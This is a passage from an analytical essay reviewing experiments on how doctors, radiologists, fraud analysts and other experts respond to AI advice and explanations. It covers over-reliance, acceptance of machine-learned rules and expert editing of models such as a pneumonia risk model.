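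The experiment is weak evidence for that, though it may be true. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without help. If they did about as well on the photographs that the model got wrong, bad advice could have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by at most about 11.5 points, even if they had followed all of it. The lay people started at 69.7 per cent, so bad advice could have lowered their accuracy by much more.

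To deal with the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they were right only on photographs that the model also got right. More students than physicians were deferential (p = 0.037), and participants with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. But people who often get cases wrong can meet this definition without deferring to the model. A physician who ignores the model and gets 11.5 per cent of cases right has a 78 per cent chance (0.885²) of being wrong on both of two photographs where the model is wrong, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

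The physicians also seemed to do best without explanations. The accuracy of their first diagnosis rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points when a prose explanation was added. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the explanation may have lowered the physicians' accuracy, made no difference or raised it a little. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, nevertheless reports as a finding that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction".

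Prose explanations did have one clear benefit for the physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.08 without the model and 0.49 with the model and prose. This matters a good deal in primary care, where a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist.

### Radiologists who read the model's reasoning

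A second experiment from 2026, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different form: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

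| Advice | GPT-4 right | Gain over no advice (points) | Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how agreement varied depending on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning was also 7.2 points better than the short answer (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points better than the list.

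Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The last column supports this when full reasoning is compared with the list of five, but radiologists agreed with wrong advice about as often with full reasoning as with the short answer. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly because more of the advice was right and radiologists accepted a larger share of the right advice. GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step. That case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if every radiologist followed the advice and would otherwise have got the case wrong.

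The researchers checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the short answer (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the short answer, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. They note that this check removes the cases where advice mattered most. Together, the checks suggest that the reasoning probably helped, but by less than 7.2 points.

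The trial compared a long explanation with a brief one, because even the short answer included some explanation. The short answer averaged 63 words, against 189 for the reasoning, and in one example it mentioned a mass in the patient's eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in the body. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, so on average the radiologists would have done better if they had rejected less of its advice.

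### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments produced their written explanations in different ways. In the dermatology experiment, a separate image classifier made the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues then gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V and told it to explain the reasons for it, including when the diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so it could only look for features of the photograph that fit the diagnosis. Its explanation showed physicians what a case for the diagnosis would look like, but not whether the classifier had based the diagnosis on good evidence.

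In radiology, the same model produced the reasoning and the diagnosis. Such reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, but a radiologist can still check the medical argument against the scan. The argument also tended to be wrong when the diagnosis was. In the step-by-step group, no wrong diagnosis came with a correct explanation, so the radiologists could in principle have treated a flaw in the reasoning as a warning. Their agreement with wrong advice suggests that they made little use of such flaws.

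The readers also differed in accuracy. On the cases where all the advice was equally right or wrong, radiologists working alone were correct 77.6 per cent of the time, so they knew enough to judge an argument about most of these patients. Physicians who are right about one photograph in nine are much less able to judge such arguments.

Part of the difference may be chance. The physicians' interval for the effect of prose ran from −20.7 to 4.4 points, and the radiologists' interval for reasoning over a short answer ran from 0.3 to 14.2. A benefit of 1 to 4 points would fit both. The tasks are too different to justify combining the two figures, but the results conflict less than the experiments' conclusions suggest.

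Both studies used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed. When advice is right 98 per cent of the time instead of 80, most doctors do best to accept nearly all of it, and explanations matter mainly for the rare errors. Better models may not make those errors easier to catch, because their mistakes may come with more convincing arguments and doctors will have less practice in finding them.

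### Wrong advice with the evidence on the screen

An explanation is most likely to prevent over-reliance when it clearly shows that the model used the wrong evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, with some advice from an ordinary model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps explaining its advice highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

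Clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without advice. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| Model | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reversed about 2 points of the 11-point drop caused by the biased models, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have undone more than half of the harm or added slightly to it. Many clinicians accepted a diagnosis of pneumonia when the heat map highlighted bones, even though they know pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Each clinician saw only three cases from a biased model. Someone who saw the same bones highlighted in many patients might eventually become suspicious, but by then the model would have misled her about many of them.

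Plausible text explanations also misled people with medical training. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice that was right 70 per cent of the time. They saw the advice alone for a quarter of the X-rays, and with a heat map, text or both for the rest. The text came from a model trained on real radiology reports.

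Across all cases, average accuracy was about the same with each of the four kinds of help. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only text did 6.2 points worse than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points worse than those who saw both. They had also liked the text better, with most ranking it first or second of the four. They thought the model with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

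Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much correct medical information each explanation contained. An explanation can accurately describe a shadow on the lung and still support the wrong diagnosis. Participants were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with text the radiologists had rated highly than when it came with no explanation. Explanations helped when good ones accompanied right advice and bad ones accompanied wrong advice. In those cases, accuracy was 7.1 points higher with text and a heat map than with text alone.

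An explanation can help a doctor reject wrong advice only if it looks worse when the advice is wrong. If engineers improve a language model's prose without improving its diagnoses, more of its wrong advice will come with good medical descriptions, and doctors will find the errors harder to spot. Adding a heat map may help because the doctor can compare it with the text and notice, for example, that the text describes the left lung while the map highlights the right.

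### Different people and different costs

The Oxford study by Nicolson and colleagues shows how much individuals can vary. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations matched parts of each image with parts of images from the training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with explanations added. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, and practice could account for it, since everyone had already seen the images twice.

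The average change was small, but six participants did better with explanations and four did worse. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent of images, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent, and their error rose by 4.4 days. That participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would. With only ten participants, some of these differences may be due to chance.

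The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have gained by trusting it more. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Sonographers normally measure a fetus and look up its age on a chart, and none of those in the study had trained to judge it by eye. They were therefore skilled people doing an unfamiliar task, as many doctors may be when they first use an AI system. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier X-ray experiment with a consistent result, in which doctors who were not specialists in the task benefited from explained advice, while specialists did not improve significantly.

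The best measure of a decision also depends on the consequences of mistakes. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with three professional fraud analysts who review card payments for an online shop. In an earlier study with the same analysts, half the payments were fraudulent, and explanations appeared to improve accuracy. In the shop's real data, 15 per cent of the payments that reach an analyst are fraudulent, so an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85 per cent of the time but catch no fraud.

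The researchers kept the real proportion and measured the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions:

1 − (revenue the shop kept / revenue it would have kept with perfect decisions).

The calculation gives more weight to expensive payments and includes the later cost of driving away honest customers or attracting more fraud. The analysts judged 500 payments under each of seven conditions. In two of them, the explanation was a placebo that named either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. TreeInterpreter is another attribution method, designed for models made of decision trees.

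| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
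| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

The analysts were most accurate with LIME's explanations, but they also lost the most money. They approved more payments when they saw these explanations, which made them right more often because most payments are honest, but the fraud they let through cost more than the extra honest sales were worth. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations improved decisions, and random features did about as well as real ones. The risk score alone saved a lot of time, and adding any kind of explanation reduced that saving.

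The study had only three analysts. They saw the explanations only after working through the conditions without them, so tiredness or habit may have affected the results. The placebos are the most valuable part of the design. If analysts had done better with SHAP than with the score alone, but no better than with random features, the benefit would have come from having something to read rather than from the content of the SHAP explanations.

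### Whether the expert should judge first

A hospital can show doctors the advice at the start or have them commit to a diagnosis first. Doctors who see the advice first may look only for evidence that fits it, while those who have already committed to a diagnosis may be too slow to change their minds. Committing first probably lowers both r and w in the accuracy formula, so it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

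Xu and colleagues had half of the participants give their own diagnosis before seeing the advice. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered after it had disappeared from the screen. Final accuracy was nearly the same, differing by 0.5 points for lay people (p = 0.650) and 2 points for physicians (p = 0.572). Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential people by an average of 8.4 points among lay participants, although this was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who also read prose.

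This is weaker evidence for letting clinicians judge first than Xu and colleagues claim, because accuracy did not improve and the measure of deference is unreliable for physicians. The chance to reconsider without the advice may also have undone some of its influence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments with New York flats give some support to judging first, because seeing the model's formula did not make its mistake harder to correct if people had already estimated the price. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic programs, in which suggestions clearly improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards.

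Whether doctors should make their own judgement before seeing the model's advice therefore depends on how good the advice is compared with the doctor. If the model is much more accurate, as in the study of fetal age, a sonographer who sticks to her first estimate does worse than one who defers. If the two are about equally good and make different mistakes, her independent opinion is valuable, and the hospital should get it before the model influences it. The hospital also needs a recorded first judgement to tell how much each doctor relies on the model. Recording one takes time, though, which may rule it out for routine scans.

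### Explanations that persuade

The instructions that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V favoured persuasive explanations. It had to justify the diagnosis, mention only signs it was certain of and add nothing else, so it could not express doubt about the diagnosis itself. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign. Unusual moles are often uneven, so the statement could be true and still mislead a lay reader. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely described signs that were not there, but acknowledge that their instructions may have made the text sound more confident.

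Lay people did not seem to respond much to the quality of the prose. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for how correct and informative it was. When the classifier was right, poor prose still improved lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than a poor heat map did. This helped them because the diagnosis was right, but it suggests that they would also have accepted a bad argument for a wrong diagnosis.

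None of these trials compared a neutral explanation with one designed to persuade the same experts, so we don't know how far a company could sway doctors with persuasive explanations. Companies do have an incentive to use them. A company that tests several styles of explanation and keeps the one that gives doctors the best average accuracy may well choose the most persuasive, because persuasion raises the average whenever the model is usually right. Even if the company ran its trial honestly, the average could hide the fact that doctors now catch fewer of the model's errors. Buyers should therefore ask for separate figures on how often doctors followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, and ask whether a placebo explanation did just as well.

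In the radiology experiment, radiologists who saw five diagnoses agreed with a wrong first choice at least twice as often as those who saw a short answer. One might expect alternatives to make doctors less inclined to settle on the first diagnosis, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that are not on it.

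## Whether understanding leads experts to accept a model

In the experiments on advice, researchers gave doctors a model and measured what they did with its advice. Outside experiments, doctors can often decline to use a model at all. Acceptance means choosing to use a system, which differs from saying that one trusts it and from relying on a single piece of its advice. One radiologist may say in a survey that she trusts a model but never open its results, while another may open them for every scan and reject most of them.

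### The charity experiment

Kayande and colleagues expected people to rate a decision support system more highly if it brought their mental model closer to the system's decision model. They tested this on MBA students with their charity task, in which a person's ratings of 20 past donors reveal the weights they give to four facts. Each student rated the same 20 donors ten times, and each time the program applied the student's weights to 200,000 invented donors and predicted how much the appeal would raise.

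Every student saw the predicted result, such as $76,654. Some also saw the maximum that anyone could raise from the database, such as $99,934. Others received corrections that compared their weights with the program's, and learned, for instance, that they greatly overestimated the importance of how often a donor had given. One group got both kinds of feedback and another got neither.

The students then rated the same donors again, and after that rated 20 new donors without the program's help. The researchers used the distance D to compare each student's weights with the true ones. They counted an improvement since the first round as lasting if it was still there with the new donors.

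| Feedback | Lasting improvement in D | Improvement that disappeared | Result with new donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 0.25 | 4.52 | $61,583 |
| Best possible result | 5.34 | 4.97 | $62,301 |
| Corrections | 5.40 | 6.33 | $62,778 |
| Both | 12.45 | 2.41 | $76,402 |

Kayande and colleagues attribute the pattern to effort and guidance. Students who knew the best possible result reported trying harder but did not know what to change. Students who received corrections knew what to change but reported less effort, perhaps because they could follow the corrections without working out the reasons. Students who got both had a reason to try and knew how to improve.

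In the published version, Kayande and colleagues say that each kind of feedback has little effect on its own. The table only partly supports this. Each kind alone produced about 5 points more lasting improvement than no feedback, so adding the two effects would give 10.5 points. The group with both reached 12.45, but with only 16 to 20 students in each group, the extra 2 points could easily be due to chance. The financial results fit the claim better. Neither kind alone raised the result by more than $1,200, while the two together raised it by almost $15,000.

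At the end, the students rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend such a program to direct marketers. Each point of lasting improvement was associated with a rating 0.045 higher, so the 12-point gap between the group with both and the group with neither corresponds to about half a point in the rating. Neither temporary improvements nor the money a student earned affected the rating.

This is fair evidence that people think better of a system once they have learned its reasoning. But the researchers controlled only which feedback students received, not how much they learned, and students who liked the program from the start may have worked harder and learned more. The experiment also did not measure acceptance, because no student could choose whether to use the program. Kayande and colleagues expect real managers to hold stronger beliefs than the students did, which would be harder to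 change.

Students lost nothing by adopting the program's weights, because those weights were the true ones. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, warn against doing the same with ordinary AI systems. If a decision-maker's mental model gradually comes to match the system's, she will rely on the system too much and stop contributing anything of her own. They want her to learn how the system processes information and where its abilities differ from hers, while keeping her own understanding of the task.

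### Useful systems that users dislike

Kayande and colleagues describe a timber company whose foremen decided how to cut tree stems. The foremen used a simulator to cut a sample of stems by their old instructions, then cut the same stems by new ones from an algorithm. They readily adopted the new instructions without having to learn the algorithm. Kayande and colleagues attribute this to a change in the foremen's mental models, but seeing the better results may have been enough.

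Few users get such a direct comparison, and without one they may misjudge what a system does for them. Berend Wierenga, in an article for Rotterdam School of Management (2014), describes two experiments with decision aids, one in which people thought of creative solutions to a business problem and another in which they designed marketing campaigns. Neither experiment found that people gave better ratings to the aids that improved their work more, and some of the correlations were significantly negative. People did tend to like aids that helped them finish sooner. They could easily notice the time they saved, but they had no campaign designed without help to compare with their own.

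Quality is particularly hard to judge in creative tasks like these, so the results may not carry over to diagnosis. But radiologists have a similar problem, because they rarely learn which cancers they would have missed without a model. A hospital that chooses a model based on its doctors' preferences may therefore not get the most helpful one.

### Rules that match what experts know

Experts also judge a model by whether it agrees with them. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) used a program to learn rules for detecting early dementia from patients' age, sex, education and answers to two standard tests. One rule classed patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. Any neurologist would count those wrong answers as signs of dementia. The researchers then restricted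 the program so that a wrong answer could count only as evidence of impairment. Accuracy was 90.7 per cent with the restriction and 90.6 per cent without it.

Two neurologists read 16 sets of rules of each kind and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow them. The first, who had worked on the project and knew its aim, gave the unrestricted rules an average of 3.25 and the restricted ones 5.56. The second, who had no connection with the project, gave them 0.25 and 2.38. Their ratings were more closely related to the number of conditions that contradicted medical knowledge than to the length of the rules. But the second neurologist rated even the restricted rules very low, so agreement with medical knowledge was far from enough to win acceptance. A 2001 follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, added a second medical problem. Experts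 were again more willing on average to use the restricted rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

The neurologists' preference did no harm here, because different rules fitted the data about equally well and the program could discard the strange ones. Elsewhere it could be harmful. If researchers had restricted a program so that beta-carotene could only lower the predicted risk of lung cancer, as many doctors once expected, the program could never have found the harm that the trial of supplements revealed. But a similar restriction on asthma would have removed the dangerous rule from the pneumonia model. Both patterns would have surprised a doctor, and she could not have known from her surprise which one to act on. Pazzani and colleagues recognise that contradictions might lead to new insights, and planned to allow them when no other condition was informative enough.

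An invented example shows what an expert gains and loses by accepting only claims she already believes. A model makes 100 claims about whether some fact raises or lowers a patient's risk, and 90 are true. The expert answers 80 per cent of such questions correctly, whether or not the model is right.

| The model's claims | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 true | 72 | 18 |
| 10 false | 2 | 8 |

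Only 2 of the 74 claims she accepts are false, so her agreement with the model is good evidence that a claim is true. But 18 of the 26 claims she rejects are true, and those 18 could have taught her something. She is also more likely to miss the model's errors if it learned from the decisions of doctors who think as she does. If she shared 8 of its 10 mistakes, she would accept 8 false claims instead of 2. A clearer explanation would not help, because it would only help her see which claims match her beliefs. She needs outside evidence, such as a trial or another hospital's records.

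### Radiologists with unexplained tools

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied what experts do when a tool disagrees with them and gives no reasons. They spent more than 500 hours over ten months with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. Each department had a neural network that reportedly performed about as well as trained radiologists. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's result, which differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers observed.

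Only the lung radiologists regularly used the results in their final diagnosis, and one called the tool "mission-critical". When the tool circled a spot they had not reported, they enlarged it, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared it with earlier scans. Another radiologist examined three such spots in one case, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis.

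The breast radiologists glanced at their tool's marks and usually dismissed them. They read more than 100 patients' images a day, with less than three minutes for each patient, and years of marks on harmless tissue had convinced most of them that checking them was a waste of time. The radiologists who judged the age of children's bones had been enthusiastic about their tool before it arrived, but Lebovitz and colleagues found that they accepted its answers without examining them closely.

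None of the three tools explained its results, so experts can evidently accept a model without an explanation. The lung radiologists did not know why the tool had circled a spot, but they could see for themselves whether it looked like a nodule. They could therefore get better at recognising the model's errors (zᴴ) without getting better at predicting its output (gᴴ). The departments also differed in their diseases, images and workload, so the study cannot show why they responded differently to their tools. The researchers also lacked full records of what later happened to the patients, so they could not determine which department was right. The breast radiologists may have been sensible to ignore a tool that wasted their time.

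The tool also could not learn from their objections. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, use case studies of AI projects in three organisations to examine how experts and developers can learn from each other. They apply Kayande's framework and argue that to close its gaps, developers must explain the model to the experts, and the experts must explain their work to the developers, who then change the model. An expert who has helped to change a model has a better reason to accept it than one who has only grown used to it. However, even if experts accept a model, an organisation may not be allowed to use it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention a Dutch government system that courts ruled unlawful because it was opaque.

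### Clinicians who take part of the advice

Treatment advice often has several parts, and an expert may accept one and reject another. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model recommended how much fluid to give and what dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Each clinician treated one patient without the model, one with its recommendation alone and two with different kinds of explanation.

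Compared with the recommendation alone, adding a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the model raised ratings of its usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and raised the model's reported effect on clinicians' confidence by 1.08 points. But clinicians chose the same treatment as the model in about 10 of 24 decisions (42 per cent) with or without an explanation, and in 8 of 24 (33 per cent) when they had not seen its advice. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect on decisions, but the ratings alone would have led a reader to expect a large one.

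The clinicians' comments as they worked showed differences in how they treated the model's advice that were not visible in the average. Seven ignored the model throughout. Twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the model, these twelve followed its advice on fluids or on vasopressors but not both. One agreed with the advice to give a vasopressor but would have waited a couple of hours to see whether fluids worked. Of the other five, some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and some accepted at least part of every recommendation.

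Negotiating, where clinicians combine half of the model's recommended treatment with their own plan, may be good medicine, since nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. But it makes the model harder to evaluate, because any evidence that its recommendations save lives applies only to the full treatment. The clinicians chose which half to keep mostly based on what they knew about the patient, so their partial acceptance is not evidence that they understood the model.

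Experts sometimes reject an explanation because it would make a model too easy to accept. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians reviewed designs for explaining a model that advises on ventilator settings. They unanimously rejected a set of simple rules that approximated the model, fearing that colleagues would mistake the rules for the whole model or learn incorrect rules from them. Two of them wrote of "false security". The physicians wanted users to know where an approximation stops fitting the model, as Páez requires.

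### Explainability and stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this moderate in some places and weak in others. Weak is more accurate, because differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the differences in trust. The results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. Given the variation they report, the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38.

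Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the analysis does not separate experts from lay people. Someone who likes a system may rate both its explanations and its reliability highly, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect. A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better, because a clear explanation of a bad model should reduce trust in it. A method that raised trust in every model would therefore be suspect.

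### Acceptance over several years

Many experts now use AI whatever they think of its explanations. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Radiology Today in 2025 that surveys suggest most radiology practices use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses data on 117,063 scans to study 389 radiologists at one American health system as they began to use a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the tool finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an alert with a heat map.

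In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the tool reported. By the second year they rejected 12 per cent, and the rate then levelled off. The tool's core functions stayed the same, so better explanations are unlikely to account for the change. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or may have become too willing to defer. Which is more likely depends on how many alerts were false. If 10 per cent were, the radiologists rejected far too many at first and close to the right number later, but if 30 per cent were, they ended up accepting many clots that did not exist. Death rates hardly changed after the tool arrived, which is reassuring, but they are too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

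Similar rates of acceptance can also come from opposite habits. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to look at it. Radiologists who looked at 8 per cent of alerts and those who looked at 45 per cent both agreed with 81 per cent of the reported clots. The first group seems to have bypassed the tool, while the second checked it closely. Radiologists in between, who looked at about 26 per cent, agreed most often, at 91 per cent.

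Accepting a model may also lead experts to neglect other evidence. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that radiologists who saw an AI prediction stayed closer to it and gave less attention to the patient's clinical history. Some shift is reasonable, because a good prediction makes the history less important. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as it would for a rational reader in the researchers' model, and only the most skilled radiologists avoided this loss.

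### When acceptance is evidence of understanding

Acceptance is evidence of understanding only if experts who understand a model are more likely to accept it than experts who don't. Suppose that half of a hospital's radiologists understand a good model, and 90 per cent of them accept it. Of the radiologists who don't understand it, 80 per cent accept it anyway, because it saves time or usually agrees with them. Then about 53 per cent of those who accept the model understand it, barely more than the 50 per cent of all the radiologists who do. If the model were bad, the radiologists who understood it would be more likely than the others to reject it.

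Acceptance with limits is more informative than unconditional acceptance. A radiologist who uses a model for adults but not for children is implying that it fails on children, which the hospital can test. The hospital could also see which of several versions of the model she accepts, including one with a familiar-looking rule that is false and one with a surprising rule that trials have confirmed. If she judges only by whether a rule matches what she already believes, she will accept the first and reject the second. If she rejects the first and accepts the second, and can point to the evidence that decided it, the hospital has good reason to think she understands what she is accepting.

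## Whether experts who understand a model can correct it

An expert who objects to one pattern in a model may want to change that pattern instead of rejecting the whole model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes researchers' hope that people who can see a model's flaws will give feedback that removes them. The table applies the four steps of correction to the pneumonia model, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk.

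| Step | What the expert has to understand | In the pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a fault | The task, well enough to recognise a wrong output or pattern | Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous |
| Locate its cause | Which part of the model or data produces it | The asthma term, and the intensive care behind it |
| Change the model or data | What else the change will affect | Other inputs may also identify asthmatics |
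| Check the result | Which cases would show whether the fix worked | Not the old records, because those asthmatics had intensive care |

A doctor may be able to notice the fault with medical knowledge alone, but the other steps also require knowledge of the model and its data. The check may also require data that nobody has.

### Telling a classifier which words matter

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested a method in which users correct a model by editing its explanations. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It shows users the words behind each prediction and lets them add words, remove them or change their importance. The program estimates how likely a word is in messages about a topic as

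(F + p) / (the sum of F + p over all words).

F is the number of times the word occurs in the messages already filed under that topic. p stands for imaginary extra occurrences. It is normally 1, and the program increases it when a user drags the word's bar up. A user who knows that "goalie" is a hockey word can therefore teach the program this in one step, without having to find hockey messages that contain it.

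The experiment had 77 participants, all lay people with little or no programming experience. They started with ten labelled messages and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only file messages in the right folder. F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Result | Explanations and word editing | Filing only |
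|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words the program used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the filed messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who saw explanations and could edit the classifier's words produced a better classifier with fewer actions than people who only filed messages. This was partly because the program used only ten words when people couldn't edit them, compared with about 36 by the end when they could. When Kulesza and colleagues later let both groups' classifiers use every word, the people who had only filed messages had the better classifiers, because they had supplied almost four times as many examples.

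Participants who understood the program better tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Most of those who saw explanations knew which words mattered. Few realised that the number of messages in each folder also affected the predictions, although the explanations included this.

### Editing a curve

In an additive model, an expert can change one curve without changing the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits. The user selects part of a curve and can smooth it, flatten it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, both for all patients and for those the edit affects, and records each change so that the user can undo it.

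The team, which included physicians and Caruana, used the tool to set the pneumonia model's asthma term to zero and to raise the predicted risk for patients over 100, whom the model had treated like people 30 years younger. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample and made the model wrong about two more of them, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The team also saw from the tool that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women, which they might otherwise have missed.

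One of the physicians edited another model, which predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis. Its curve for temperature dipped slightly between 39.4 and 40 °C. The physician suspected that doctors had delayed treatment to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, and flattened the dip so that children with these temperatures would not miss care. The curve for rapid breathing also had odd fluctuations. A straight line would have removed them, but also a plateau that covers many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to have sepsis. The physician chose a smaller change that kept the plateau.

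The physicians needed both medical knowledge and a readable model to make these edits. But they belonged to the research team, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the edits helped any patients.

In an invented example, a model puts a pneumonia patient's log-odds of death at −2.4, of which asthma contributes −0.4. Her predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e²·⁴), or about 8 per cent. Setting the asthma term to zero raises her log-odds to −2.0 and her risk to about 12 per cent. Her doctor can be confident that 8 per cent was too low but has no particular reason to think 12 per cent is right, because zero means that asthma makes no difference, and the doctor believes it makes pneumonia worse. Wang and colleagues describe their own asthma edit as conservative for this reason.

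The edited model could still lower an asthmatic's predicted risk through another input. Suppose it also includes inhaler use, which contributes −0.3 to the same patient's log-odds, again because asthmatics received better care. Setting both the asthma and inhaler terms to zero would bring her log-odds to −1.7 and her risk to about 15 per cent.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model could completely undo the correction. If exactly the same patients had asthma and inhalers, the new model could give inhalers −0.7, and her risk would return to 8 per cent. GAM Changer offers some protection because it compares the patients an edit affects with all patients and lists the inputs that differ most, and inhalers would be near the top. The doctor would still have to decide whether to remove the inhaler term too, since inhalers may also indicate other lung diseases that the model should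 account for.

### Correcting named concepts

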